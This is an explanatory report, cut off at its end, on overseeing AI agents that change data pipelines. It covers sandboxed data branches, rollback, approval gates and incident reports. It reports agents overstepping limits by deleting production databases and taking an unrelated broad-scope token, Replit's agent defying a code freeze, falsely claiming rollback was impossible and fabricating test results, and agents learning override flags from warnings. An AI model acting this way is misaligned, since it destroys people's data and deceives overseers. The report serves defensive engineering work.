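# Human oversight, sandboxing and rollback for AI agents that change enterprise data pipelines

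## Data pipelines, the agents that change them, and the controls on them

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that reads source tables, transforms them and writes new tables for other people and programs to use. Companies rely on pipelines for sales reports, invoices and data for machine-learning models, and data engineers spend a good part of their time repairing them. Some companies have begun to give that work to AI agents. A pipeline agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading logs, querying data, and writing and running pipeline code. It can fix a broken report overnight, but it can also delete a table or put wrong amounts on a thousand invoices. Engineers therefore have the agent try out changes in isolated environments (sandboxes), record versions they can return to (rollback), limit its spending, and require human approval at certain points.

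### Pipelines and lakehouses

*Data pipeline quality* (Foidl, Golendukhina and colleagues, 2024) divides a pipeline into four parts: the sources, the processing steps, the storage for raw and intermediate data, and the "sinks" that receive the finished data. The steps form a graph without loops, in which the output of one step is the input of the next. Some pipelines process records as they arrive, while others run in batches on a schedule, such as once a night.

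Suppose an online marketplace's shop software fills two source tables: `orders`, with one row per order (the seller, the date, the amount), and `refunds`, with one row per refund. Every night at two, a job reads both and writes `daily_revenue`, which records each seller's orders minus refunds for each day, with one row per seller per day. A finance dashboard plots that table for the managers, and a billing job charges each seller a 10% commission on the revenue it records. These tables and jobs are all in production, meaning that people and other systems rely on them now. The blast radius of a change is everything the change can affect. For a change to `daily_revenue`, that includes the dashboard, the billing job and every seller who gets a bill. Billing is an ordinary use of a pipeline. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter of guidance for reliability engineers, lists billing reports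 among its examples and illustrates a correctness error with a customer who pays too much or too little.

Many companies keep such tables in a lakehouse, which stores them as files in cloud storage, in open formats such as Parquet, that several different engines can read and write directly. In a traditional database, by contrast, one program controls both the stored data and the computation on it. Databricks' *What is a data lakehouse* (2020) lists openness and the separation of storage from computation among the lakehouse's features, and Armbrust, Ghodsi and colleagues predicted in *Lakehouse* that the design would replace the older data warehouse. Its practical attraction is that one step can be a SQL query and the next a Python script over the same files.

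A lakehouse gives a weaker guarantee than a database, which can group several writes into a transaction so that readers see all of them or none. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, point out that the usual lakehouse table format protects each table separately, while most writes come from pipelines that touch several tables. Suppose the marketplace's nightly run writes a new `daily_revenue` and then crashes before the billing job has written its table of charges. The two tables are then inconsistent with each other, even though each is valid on its own. Tagliabue and colleagues also observe that an agent on such a system needs access to the raw files, the systems that run Python and, for debugging, a SQL engine, which makes it much harder to restrict than a database user.

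### Why pipelines break

Much of what breaks a pipeline happens outside it. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of failure into six classes: bad data, schema changes (changes to a table's columns or their types), other changes in the source systems, infrastructure faults, scheduling faults, and problems with machine-learning models. The symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause.

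Whether a fault stops the pipeline matters a great deal to anyone supervising repairs. A loud failure stops the run with an error, while a silent failure lets the run finish and leaves wrong data. If the shop team renames the column `amount` to `order_total`, the nightly query refers to a column that no longer exists, and the run stops. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) describes the same outcome when a column is dropped but a later step still uses it. If the team instead keeps the name and starts storing pence in place of pounds, the job finishes and every seller's revenue is a hundred times too high. *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2023) treats a runtime error as the fortunate case for this reason. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) lists changed value standards and sudden shifts in row counts among faults that are hard to catch because they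 are silent.

The timing of data also causes errors. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) notes that production data arrives late, twice, out of order, and again after a crash. If a refund from Monday reaches the table on Wednesday, it will be missing from Monday's row unless the job goes back for it, and a job that doesn't check for duplicates will count a repeated delivery of orders twice. A ticket that asks for a daily revenue table will rarely mention these problems, because it is the engineer who knows about them. *Has AI-Generated SQL Impacted Data Quality?* (Gavish, 2026) describes a real case: a model of daily investment activity loaded only records with a recent update time, so it missed late corrections from the source system that fell outside that window.

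Software updates break pipelines too. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) bases its test case on the release of NumPy 2.0, a numerical library, which crashed jobs that used version 2.0 of pandas, a library for handling tables.

Little is known about how common each cause is. Foidl and colleagues read 100 data-related issues from open-source projects and traced 33% to incorrect data types. They found few issues in the transformation step, and suspect that this is because incorrect transformations raise no immediate error and so go undetected. Any count based on bug reports would share this bias. Gavish reviewed 1,000 investigations from one month, across hundreds of customer environments, and attributed roughly 10% of the problems to code. He concedes that the method was not fully scientific and that the figure is probably too low. If the figure is even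 roughly right, an agent that can only edit pipeline code will often be dealing with faults that originate elsewhere.

### A repair, step by step

Return to the renamed column. The two o'clock run has stopped, and an agent starts work.

1. It reads the log and finds that the query asked `orders` for a column called `amount`.
2. It inspects the tables. `orders` now has a column `order_total` and no `amount`, and a few sample rows suggest that the values mean the same thing.
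3. It edits the job's code to read `order_total`.
4. It runs the job and looks at the result.
5. It publishes: the new `daily_revenue` replaces the old one, and the dashboard and the billing job pick it up.

The inspection is the weak point. If `order_total` includes tax and `amount` did not, the repaired job runs without errors, but every commission is too high.

Tagliabue and Greco of Bauplan Labs, which makes a lakehouse platform, built a prototype of this loop. They deliberately broke a two-step pipeline with the NumPy mismatch and gave the agent tools to fetch logs, query tables and start runs. The agent worked on a data branch, a line of changes that starts from production data but leaves production untouched. A verifier, a fixed program outside the agent's control, then accepted or rejected the branch. A sample run with the model Sonnet 4.5 went through the whole sequence. Other models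 did worse, and GPT-5-mini failed, but Tagliabue and Greco saw no disruption of the lakehouse in the failed runs. They present the work as a feasibility demonstration and publish no success rates.

Eshun and colleagues give their agents less freedom. In their worked example, an upstream team renames `customer_id` to `cust_id`, and a schema check fails. The agents identify fourteen dependent models and two dashboards, find a similar incident from four months earlier, and choose a remedy from a fixed library of approved procedures. The remedy produces a pull request (a proposed code change that a colleague can review before it takes effect), one engineer approves it, and the system reprocesses the affected data. If no procedure fits, the agents may only report their findings to a person. This rules out inventive repairs, including good ones. The example illustrates a proposed design, and the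 paper reports no deployment.

### Six kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is *destroyed data*, where the agent drops or overwrites a table such as `orders`. Coding agents have already deleted production databases. *Partly published results* are less dramatic and easier to miss. A run updates some tables but not others that should change with them, so the dashboard shows new revenue while charges are still based on the old figures.

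*Silently wrong data* can come from a very small edit. Suppose the agent rewrites the nightly query so that it joins `orders` to `refunds` before summing the amounts. An order of £100 with two refunds of £10 then appears twice, once for each refund. The query computes £200 − £20 = £180 instead of £80, and the seller pays £18 in commission when £8 is due. Gavish found a similar mistake in a customer's pipeline, where a table with several rows per user inflated viewing figures.

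A repair can also *hide the real fault*. After the rename, an agent could make the error disappear by treating the missing amount as zero. The run succeeds and the alert clears, but the marketplace's sales count as zero while its refunds are still subtracted. IBM's *A list of the 13 most common pipeline data issues (with examples)* distinguishes proximal from root causes and notes that anyone can reset a pipeline, but few people go on to find out what went wrong. Language models make this worse because, as Eshun and colleagues warn, they produce a fluent account of the cause whether or not the evidence supports it. If the system then stores that episode as a success, later diagnoses may draw on it. Eshun and colleagues' design therefore labels each stored repair as confirmed by a person or only by an automatic check.

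*Runaway consumption* covers wasted money and overloaded machines. IBM's *What is agentic AI data engineering?* gives the example of an agent that reprocesses massive volumes of data during business hours. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (2021) describes the same danger in ordinary batch jobs, which can overload downstream services with requests and run up high costs when they process an entire dataset at once. An agent's wrong fix can also set off new alerts, which trigger further fixes.

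The last class is *access or disclosure beyond the task*. An agent that repairs `daily_revenue` does not need customers' names, but the logs and sample rows it reads may contain them, and a hosted model receives whatever the agent reads. Malicious software is another route to such access or disclosure, and an agent that can install packages or reach the internet can bring it in.

### The five controls

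In isolated testing, the agent's changes run where they cannot affect production, usually on a data branch with restricted network access. A verifier then checks the result before the merge, which makes the branch's changes the new production state in a single step.

Versioning keeps a snapshot of each table (its recorded state at one moment) together with the code that made it. Rollback returns both to an earlier recorded state.

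A confidence threshold lets an agent apply a change without review when the estimated probability that the change is correct is above a set value. The sample policy of Eshun and colleagues sets a minimum of 0.8 for reruns of past data, but it also requires a person to approve each rerun, so the threshold only determines which reruns reach the reviewer.

A consumption limit caps the compute, money, time or attempts an agent may use, or the rows it may alter. The same policy permits five automatic retries per pipeline per day.

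An approval gate holds a change until an authorised person accepts it. Under a policy that gates schema changes, the agent may recommend a change to a schema, but only a person can carry it out.

| Control | Failure classes it targets | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated testing | Destroyed data; partly published results; silently wrong data, if the verifier tests for it; access beyond the task | Prevents and detects |
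| Versioning and rollback | Destroyed data; partly published results; silently wrong data, once someone has found it | Undoes |
| Confidence threshold | Silently wrong data; a repair that hides the real fault | Prevents |
| Consumption limit | Runaway consumption; destroyed data, if the cap counts rows | Prevents |
| Approval gate | Destroyed data; silently wrong data; a repair that hides the real fault; access beyond the task | Prevents and detects |

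A team can roll back a bad table only after noticing that it is wrong. Crashes are noticed immediately, but in Kothari's example a wrong revenue table is discovered a quarter later, after the marketplace has sent out a quarter's worth of bills. Rollback restores `daily_revenue`, but it does not recall the bills, recover money already spent or undo the disclosure of customer data. It also removes the good rows that arrived after the bad ones, which is why Google pairs restoring an earlier version with reprocessing the missing data.

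Prevention avoids these problems where it works. Limits and isolation can work without anyone judging whether a change is right. Thresholds and approval gates depend on the judgement of the model or a person, and either can judge poorly. Eshun and colleagues expect that when the agent is usually right, people will come to approve its changes without properly checking them.

### The kinds of evidence

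An incident report can establish that a failure happened, and often how, but it cannot give a failure rate, because nobody writes up the uneventful runs. A system design shows that someone can build a mechanism, and a formal model shows what the mechanism guarantees if its assumptions hold. Much of this work comes from people with a platform to sell, including Tagliabue and Greco. Experiments give failure rates, but only for the tasks tested. Kothari built the 40 tasks of *ArrivalBench* to isolate timing faults, so its failure rates do not carry over to an average company's pipelines. Measurements of load and cost apply to particular systems and workloads, and may be quite different for a company with other tables and agents. Product documents establish what a vendor offers. Google Cloud's *Data Engineering Agent overview*, for instance, states that the agent cannot execute pipelines and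 that a person must review them and then run or schedule them. Studies of human reviewers are needed to find out whether that person would notice an error such as a commission of £18 that should have been £8.

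## Incident reports: agents that destroyed production data

Most first-hand accounts of agents destroying production data involve coding agents and the databases behind websites and apps. They are relevant to pipelines because pipeline agents have similar tools and credentials.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

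According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. To do this, it searched the files and found an API token (a string that lets a program send commands to Railway) in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including `volumeDelete`. The agent deleted the production data with a single request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, he says. He adds that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

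On Saturday morning the rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway published its account on 28 April. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, prints the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. It also confirms that a deletion through the API took effect immediately with no undo, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. Crane claims that nobody could restrict a Railway token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single environment of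 a single project, and that this one had the widest scope available, though he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab lists for scripts differ in how much of an account they reach, but he mentions none that can only manage domains.

Crane is the only source for what happened inside the editor. Railway could see the request arrive, but only PocketOS and Cursor could see the credential mismatch or the search for a key. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

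Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed to ABC News that the data was recovered (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data again. PocketOS was without its recent records for about two days, although both Crane and Cooper say the restoration took thirty minutes once they were in contact.

It's less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab describes off-site "disaster backups" that Railway keeps in case of hardware failure. He also says the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which would mean Crane was wrong to think they had been destroyed. Either way, PocketOS could not reach a recent copy by itself and had little reason to expect help. Eleven days before the incident, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another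 customer who asked for recovery that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

Several secondary reports still have the outcome wrong. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine also reports an incomplete recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources, a claim that is not in Crane's post.

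### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin of the software-business community SaaStr was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The *SaaStr* page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, dates the deletion to 18 July 2025 and also mentions fabricated test results.

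The agent was under a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but according to SaaStr's own account it kept changing code despite repeated instructions to stop, eleven of them in capitals. The freeze existed only in the chat because Replit had no setting to enforce one. Development and live use also shared a single database, so the agent tried out its changes on live records. SaaStr admits that it had never suspected this. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible.

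The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback could not help because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that expressly includes database changes. SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation, and says the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

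Replit responded within days. It began giving each app separate development and production databases, improved its rollback, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode amounts to a real code freeze.

### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to a personal website's live database, hosted on Supabase, and let the agent repair the schema. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July and quotes the developer, who wrote on Reddit that the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes.

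The data was lost through Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with a description in the code. Prisma records each change to the structure in a file called a migration. To work out the structure these files produce together, it replays them in a second, disposable "shadow database", which it first empties without asking for confirmation. In the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) explains that the agent ran the command `prisma migrate diff` and supplied the address of the production database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, and the two for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations had never included them.

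In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026), of the company behind Prisma, confirms that putting one address in the wrong field has this effect and that Prisma's documentation warns against it. The command doesn't look destructive, so a reviewer who scanned the agent's commands for words like "drop" or "reset" would have let it through. Antipov says backups and data from other places saved much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill the site.

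A similar complaint, *Critical Bug Report*, appeared on a Google developer forum. A user had asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to sort out an administrator's access to an app, and afterwards found the whole Supabase database empty. The agent said it had tried to reset a password. This account is based only on that post.

### A pipeline that repaired itself

In the closest case from a data pipeline, fixed rules rather than a language model made the repairs. *I Tried to Build a Self-Healing Data Pipeline* (anushakovi, 2026), by a data engineer writing under a username, describes a pipeline that loaded data from six source systems into a warehouse. When a source system changed a column from text to whole numbers, the pipeline detected the mismatch, retried three times and fell back on its recovery rule, which was to skip the malformed records, log the problem, load the rest and alert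 the engineers on Slack.

The skipped records were 23% of the day's transactions. The dashboards updated, revenue looked a little low for a Tuesday, and nobody asked why. On Thursday the finance team reconciled its figures and found a $1.2 million discrepancy. By then leadership had received two days of wrong reports and a marketing team had adjusted its weekly budget. An AI query tool had also given a product manager results that showed engagement falling when it was stable.

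The same fault could affect the marketplace's nightly `daily_revenue` table. If a day's orders came to £100,000, with no refunds, and the job skipped 23% of them by value, the table would show £77,000. The billing job would then charge £7,700 in commission instead of the £10,000 due, and no step would report an error.

The pipeline had a check for such cases. A load was supposed to pause for human review if more than 5% of the values in a critical column were missing, or if the number of rows differed by more than 30% from the seven-day average. Because of a configuration mistake, the pipeline only logged a message and continued the load. The thresholds were also too loose. On an ordinary day, a 23% loss of rows is within the 30% limit, so the row count alone would not have stopped the load even if the pause had worked.

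The business had set the original policy, telling the engineers that late data was worse than imperfect data. Afterwards anushakovi asked the same people whether they would rather see "data unavailable" or numbers that were silently 23% low, and they all chose "data unavailable". In the rebuilt pipeline, any material problem with a financial table stops the load. Less critical tables still load, with a warning on the dashboard and a status field that other programs can read. A language-model agent could easily skip the bad rows too.

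| Case | Action | Instruction in force | Control missing or failed | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One API request deleted the production volume | Rules against guessing and against destructive git commands | Narrow token; confirmation; delayed deletion; a recent backup within the customer's reach | Railway restored the data about two days later |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deletion of the live database | Code freeze, repeated in capitals | Separate development database; any means of enforcing the freeze | Rollback, which the agent had called impossible |
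| Personal site on Supabase, July 2026 | Live database passed to Prisma as a disposable one | Permission to run commands and fix the schema; no reported prohibition | Separate test database; restricted access; confirmation | Much of it from backups and other sources, the rest by rebuilding |
| Antigravity user | Database emptied during work on an access problem | Request to fix administrator access | Not reported | By hand |
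| Self-healing pipeline | 23% of a day's transactions skipped, the rest loaded | Business preference for imperfect data over late data | A pause that only wrote to the log; a loose row-count threshold | Finance found the gap; the account describes no repair of the data |

### Written instructions as controls

Crane concludes from his case that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives ahead of every task, are "advisory, not enforcing". Techzine argues the same. An instruction is part of the model's input, so it affects which commands the model is likely to produce, but nothing checks those commands against it afterwards. Railway's service checked that the token was valid and ran the deletion. If permissions forbid a command, the service refuses it regardless of the agent's input or reasoning.

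The Replit incident best supports this. Lemkin explicitly told the agent many times not to make changes, and it made them anyway. The PocketOS incident supports it less well than Crane suggests. The rule his agent quoted to him forbids destructive commands in git, the version-control system for code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A rule against guessing did apply, but an agent that mistakes its assumption for a fact will not notice that it is guessing. In the July 2026 case, no report mentions any prohibition. Of these three deletions, only Replit's clearly shows an agent breaking a written ban on what it did. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the order and ran more commands.

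One clear case shows that an instruction can fail, but written rules may still prevent most accidents. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. If an agent follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000 and the rule applies 20 times a day, the agent will break it once every 50 days on average. That failure rate is tolerable for a rule about code formatting, but it would be ruinous for a rule against deleting the order history.

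Controls written in software can also turn out to be advisory. The pause in anushakovi's pipeline was software and stopped nothing. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to hold the agent to read-only work, but Crane reports that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in its enforcement. Madden describes database tools whose warnings name the flag that overrides them, so an agent can learn from the error message how to bypass them. He blames this for a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The useful test of a control is to attempt the forbidden action somewhere harmless and see whether it fails.

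### Was the platform at fault?

Madden calls such deletions "tool failures." Crane, too, considers Railway's failings arguably worse than Cursor's. Cooper, however, described the agent to Leib as a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions, though he also said that the endpoint it used lacked the delayed deletion Railway applied elsewhere. Railway's customers were also divided. In a thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one comment calls the scope of Railway's tokens dangerous, and another says that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine.

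All three have something at stake. Madden is promoting Prisma 8, which has neither a reset command nor a shadow database. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he posted. Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's own tools for agents.

One way to weigh the claim is to consider what the same agent mistakes would have done on a changed platform. Crane would have undone the deletion if the API had delayed it for 48 hours. Replit's agent would have deleted only test records if development had used a separate database. The July command would have had nothing to wipe if there had been no shadow database. Each change would have been enough to protect the production data, and each of the three companies has now announced the one that applied to its platform.

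The platform let one bad request do enormous damage, but the agent's improvisation produced that request. Abdelwahab says that Railway's service treated the request exactly as it would treat one from an automated deployment script, but such a script stops when it hits a credential error. The agent searched unrelated files for another key and then deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

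For a company that uses agents, changing the platform is still more practical than changing the model, because the company can restrict a token today but cannot retrain the model. Restricting tokens can block actions the agent never needs, such as deleting `orders`, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the actions that make up the agent's job. A pipeline agent needs permission to write `daily_revenue`, and that permission allows it to write wrong values as well as right ones.

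### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied with a list of the rules it had been working under and an admission that it had violated every one. Most of the coverage led with this reply. Crane presents it as the agent's testimony, and Business Today even credited the agent with a detailed analysis of the guardrails it had ignored.

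The reply is weak evidence of cause because the model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that already implied guilt. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that earlier studies have found agents flattering their users. The model can read the session log, so it may well report correctly which command it ran, but it has no similar record of why it ran it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. That may be true, but it could equally have mixed up two volume identifiers, or produced the command without any regard to environments, and still have written the same apology.

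Replit's agent shows how unreliable these statements can be. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score the catastrophe, gave it 95 out of 100. Nobody can check whether it panicked, but Lemkin could check its claim that rollback was impossible, and that claim was false.

An agent's report can still be useful as an alarm. According to Antipov, the agent in the July 2026 case went from sending routine progress messages to warning that it had to stop and check for damage, and then said plainly that it had destroyed the database. The developer could verify that by looking at the database. Better evidence of the cause lies outside the model, in the request that reached Railway, the scope of the token and the address in the Prisma command.

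### Which failures get reported

Nobody has counted the agents that hold production credentials, or the sessions that end without harm. In *Poll*, Herb Sutter writes that he regularly hears of agents deleting production data. He polled his readers about it, but respondents to such a poll are self-selected. anushakovi reports that in six months, automatic retries resolved 847 failed tasks and the schema check caught three breaking changes, but a bad repair that nobody noticed would not appear in these counts.

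The accounts also come from people who were embroiled in a dispute or embarrassed by what happened, and some details are inconsistent. Crane quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive on X, but later complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly. In the opening line, anushakovi says the pipeline served bad data for six hours, but the story that follows runs from Tuesday to Thursday.

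Dramatic failures also get more attention. Crane's post about the nine-second deletion and the agent's confession drew more than 6.8 million views, by Leib's count. Tom's Hardware ran a similarly dramatic headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A revenue table that runs 2% low for a quarter makes a poor story, and quite possibly nobody notices the error. Incident reports must therefore overrepresent deletions relative to silent errors, probably by a lot. A company that chose its controls from the headlines would guard mainly against the failure that is easier to reverse. PocketOS and SaaStr got their data back, and the owner of the Supabase site recovered much of his, but in the pipeline case the marketing team had already moved its budget.

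## System designs and formal models: data branches, atomic publication and rollback

PocketOS recovered its database because Railway could restore a copy that PocketOS itself could not reach. A lakehouse with versioned tables routinely keeps earlier copies, and anyone with the right permissions can go back to one. The same records let a pipeline publish several tables in a single step. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in detail, and *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same six authors, reports on its use in production. Three of the six work for Bauplan Labs, which makes the system, and the other three are at universities.

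### Snapshots, commits and branches

The `daily_revenue` table is stored in Parquet files, and jobs never edit an existing file. A job that changes the table writes new files and then a new snapshot, which lists the files that now make up the table. If Tuesday's run adds a thousand rows, the new snapshot lists all the old files plus one more. Engineers call this copy-on-write. The two versions share their unchanged files, so keeping the older one takes little extra space.

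A catalogue, which is a relational database, records each table's current snapshot. Replacing a snapshot takes a single update to the catalogue, so a reader gets either the old table or the new one. Apache Iceberg, the table format that Bauplan uses, provides this guarantee for each table separately.

GitLake extends versioning to the whole lakehouse. Whenever a job changes a table, the catalogue records a commit in the same update. Each commit has an identifier, a pointer to the previous commit, and a map from every table to its snapshot at that moment. An analyst can add the identifier to a query to read the tables as they stood then, which engineers call time travel.

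A branch is a movable pointer to the latest commit in a line of commits, and production is the branch called `main`. Creating a branch only adds a pointer to an existing commit, so it copies no data. Sheng and colleagues found that it usually takes less than a tenth of a second. When an agent rewrites `daily_revenue` on its own branch, that branch moves to a new commit and `main` does not move.

A merge creates a new commit on the destination branch and adds the table snapshots that the destination lacks from the source branch. It changes only the catalogue's records and moves no files, however large the tables are. If both branches have changed the same table since they separated, the changes can conflict, and someone has to choose between them. On Bauplan, such conflicts occur about ten times in 100,000 attempts.

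### Where the design comes from

Tagliabue and colleagues trace the idea to multi-version concurrency control, a technique that databases such as Postgres use to serve many users at once. The database keeps older versions of its data, so each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. If a value is 500 when one user's transaction begins and another user then changes it, the first user still reads 500. Each transaction publishes either all its changes at the end or none of them, and two transactions cannot both commit conflicting changes based on outdated reads.

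A lakehouse lacks the single controlling program that makes this possible. A pipeline step may be a Python function that writes its output straight to cloud storage while a separate scheduler tracks whether the function has finished. If the process dies after writing the file but before the function returns, the scheduler records a failure even though the new file is already in place. Nothing connects the scheduler to the storage, so the file may not be removed.

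Data engineers have long had a partial remedy, the write-audit-publish pattern. A job writes its output to a staging area that readers don't use, and moves it into production only after a set of checks has run on it there. A team that builds this by hand has to build and maintain it for each pipeline. A branch provides a staging area that covers every table.

Two older tools already offered branches for data. Nessie is an open-source catalogue that adds commits, branches and merges to Iceberg tables. lakeFS does something similar for data lakes, and Katz (2024), in *Anatomy of a lakeFS Repository*, describes it as Git-like version control scaled up for large data. MotherDuck's *Git for Data Applied*, a vendor's comparison, lists Nessie and Bauplan as tools that branch without copying data, and DuckLake as one that keeps snapshots but has no branches.

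Sheng and colleagues say that GitLake differs from Nessie in speed and in having a command for running a pipeline that creates and merges the branch automatically. This is useful because neither an engineer nor an agent can forget to do it, but it isn't unique to Bauplan. RAT's *Nessie Branching* describes another data platform that gives every pipeline run its own Nessie branch.

### A run that fails after the first of three tables

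Suppose the marketplace's nightly pipeline writes `daily_revenue`, then `charges` (the 10% commission), then `invoices` (the amount each seller must pay). On Tuesday at 02:00 it processes Monday's sales. One seller has revenue of £1,000, a charge of £100 and an invoice for £100.

On Tuesday, a £200 refund comes in for one of Monday's orders. Wednesday's run recalculates Monday's figures, writes £800 to `daily_revenue`, and crashes before it updates `charges`. What readers of the two tables then see depends on where the run was writing.

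| Monday's figures for the seller | Before the failed run | After it, if it wrote directly to `main` | After it, if it wrote to a temporary branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `daily_revenue` | £1,000 | £800 | £1,000 |
| `charges` | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| `invoices` | £100 | £100 | £100 |

With direct writes, the seller pays 12.5% commission on the revenue that the dashboard shows, and programs that read the tables get no error. With a temporary branch, production still shows the results of the last successful run.

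Sheng and colleagues give the procedure in four steps, where B is the branch on which someone starts the run:

1. The platform creates a temporary branch B′ from B.
2. The pipeline writes its tables to B′, one commit per table.
3. Data tests and any checks the user has defined run on B′.
4. If nothing has raised an error, the platform merges B′ into B and deletes B′.

They call this a transactional run. If it fails, the temporary branch stays open, and Bauplan's *Transactional pipelines* confirms that the tables written before the failure remain there. An engineer can therefore inspect the £800 figure that never reached `main`. The extra bookkeeping adds little to a large nightly job, but Sheng and colleagues concede that the design is less suited to very frequent, small updates.

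The figures in the last column agree with each other but are out of date, because the refund is missing from all three tables. For billing, this is probably the better way to fail, and the business users in anushakovi's account came to the same view.

A dashboard can still mix old and new data if it queries `daily_revenue` just before a merge and `charges` just after it. To prevent this, it has to specify the same commit in both queries.

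A transactional run will publish wrong data unless a check in step 3 catches it. If a faulty join turns an £8 charge into £18, the run finishes normally and all three tables contain the same error. This error is harder to spot than a half-published run because the tables agree with each other.

### What Databricks and Snowflake already offer

Sheng and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that neither Snowflake nor Databricks, the leading commercial lakehouses, had a ready-made way to run a pipeline as a transaction. Databricks partly addressed this in March 2026, when it released transactions across several tables as a public preview. According to Databricks' *Transactions*, a user can put a series of SQL statements between `BEGIN ATOMIC` and `END`, and if any statement fails, all of them roll back.

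This would protect the marketplace's three tables if all the steps were SQL that inserted, updated or deleted rows. But a transaction can involve at most 100 tables, and it can write only to tables that Databricks manages and that have a particular catalogue feature switched on. Statements that create, alter or drop a table must run outside the transaction, so an agent that repairs a pipeline by adding a column cannot include that change in the transaction.

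The later *GitLake* paper claims more narrowly that the two companies offer no transactions for pipelines in more than one language. This is consistent with the Databricks documentation, which describes transactions made of SQL statements. A Python program can open a transaction through a database connection, do its own calculations and send SQL back, but Databricks ends the session after ten minutes without activity. The engineer also has to write the transaction into the program, whereas Bauplan applies one to every run.

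Snowflake and Databricks both have time travel for past versions of a table, and according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*, users can restore dropped objects until the retention period ends. Sheng and colleagues therefore overstate another problem in *GitLake* when they write that if generated code drops a table in a current analytics system, there may be no obvious built-in way to undo it or to query the data as it was. Bauplan's advantage is that it can return many tables to the same point in time.

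### The Alloy model and its counterexample

To find out whether a data branch behaves like a database transaction, Sheng and colleagues built a model in Alloy, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. Alloy's software searches all the possibilities up to a chosen size for one that breaks a stated rule.

The model contains tables, snapshots, commits and branches. A commit maps each table to at most one snapshot and records its parent, and a branch points to exactly one commit. At the start there is one branch, `main`, and one commit. The only write operation, `createTable`, takes a branch and a table. It creates a new snapshot and a new commit whose parent is the branch's previous commit, then points the branch to the new commit. A pipeline is an ordered list of tables, and a run creates them one by one until it finishes or fails.

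The model first reproduced the contrast between writing directly to `main` and writing to a temporary branch. Alloy then found a sequence of permitted steps that leads to a half-published pipeline anyway. With the marketplace's tables, it would go like this:

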